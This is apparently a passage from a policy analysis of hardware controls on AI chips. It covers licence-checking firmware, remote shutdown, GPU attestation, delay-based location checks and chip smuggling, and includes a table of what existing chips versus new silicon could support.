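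This answers the objection to the present act, but Foster plans to go further next year. His next proposal would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The issuer could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This may worry foreign buyers more than a remote off switch. A buyer can block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but the disconnected chip would still need a valid licence to run. Requiring several parties' signatures, as in the flexHEG proposal, would at least prevent one government from controlling the licences alone.

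NVIDIA can already revoke a chip's certificate, which would hurt a foreign bank that relies on attestation but hardly affect a smuggler.

### What can be ready in time

| Demand | What software or firmware can do on chips already sold | What needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies: keep weights from the server's owner | Turn on confidential mode on Hopper and later GPUs | Encryption of HBM, and CPUs that withstand memory interposers |
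| Cloud customers: proof of what a server runs | Link the CPU's report to the GPU's | CPU attestation keys that survive a physical attack |
| Governments: find diverted chips | Check location by delay on GPUs that can attest | Replies after a fixed delay, and keys that are harder to extract |
| Governments: stop diverted chips | Firmware that asks for a licence, if the owner installs it | Enforcement that an owner can't remove |
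| Foreign buyers: no hidden control by the maker | The maker can publish its firmware's source code | A root of trust that the buyer controls |

The act's schedule leaves time only for software measures. If Commerce waited until mid-2027 to ask for a new circuit and designers needed three years, the first chips with it would arrive around 2030. Designers might finish sooner, since NVIDIA's engineers added the H100's firewall late in development.

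It would make sense to begin with delay checks on existing chips and to build the fixed-delay reply and better key protection into designs that are starting now. This would quickly give governments an imperfect check, but smugglers would have several years to look for a way around it. AI companies have less to gain from a quick start, because software can't stop the physical attacks that worry them most.

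Licence checks would be the hardest to introduce early, because owners could refuse the new firmware and chips already smuggled would probably never receive it.

Chips already abroad are a problem for location checks too. The 2025 drafts apply before someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. An H100 already running in Malaysia would fall under the rule only when it moved again, and a smuggler would not ask for permission to move it. Fleet Intelligence can reach such chips sooner, but only if the operator agrees to run it or needs NVIDIA's goodwill to buy more chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists Hopper systems as supported.
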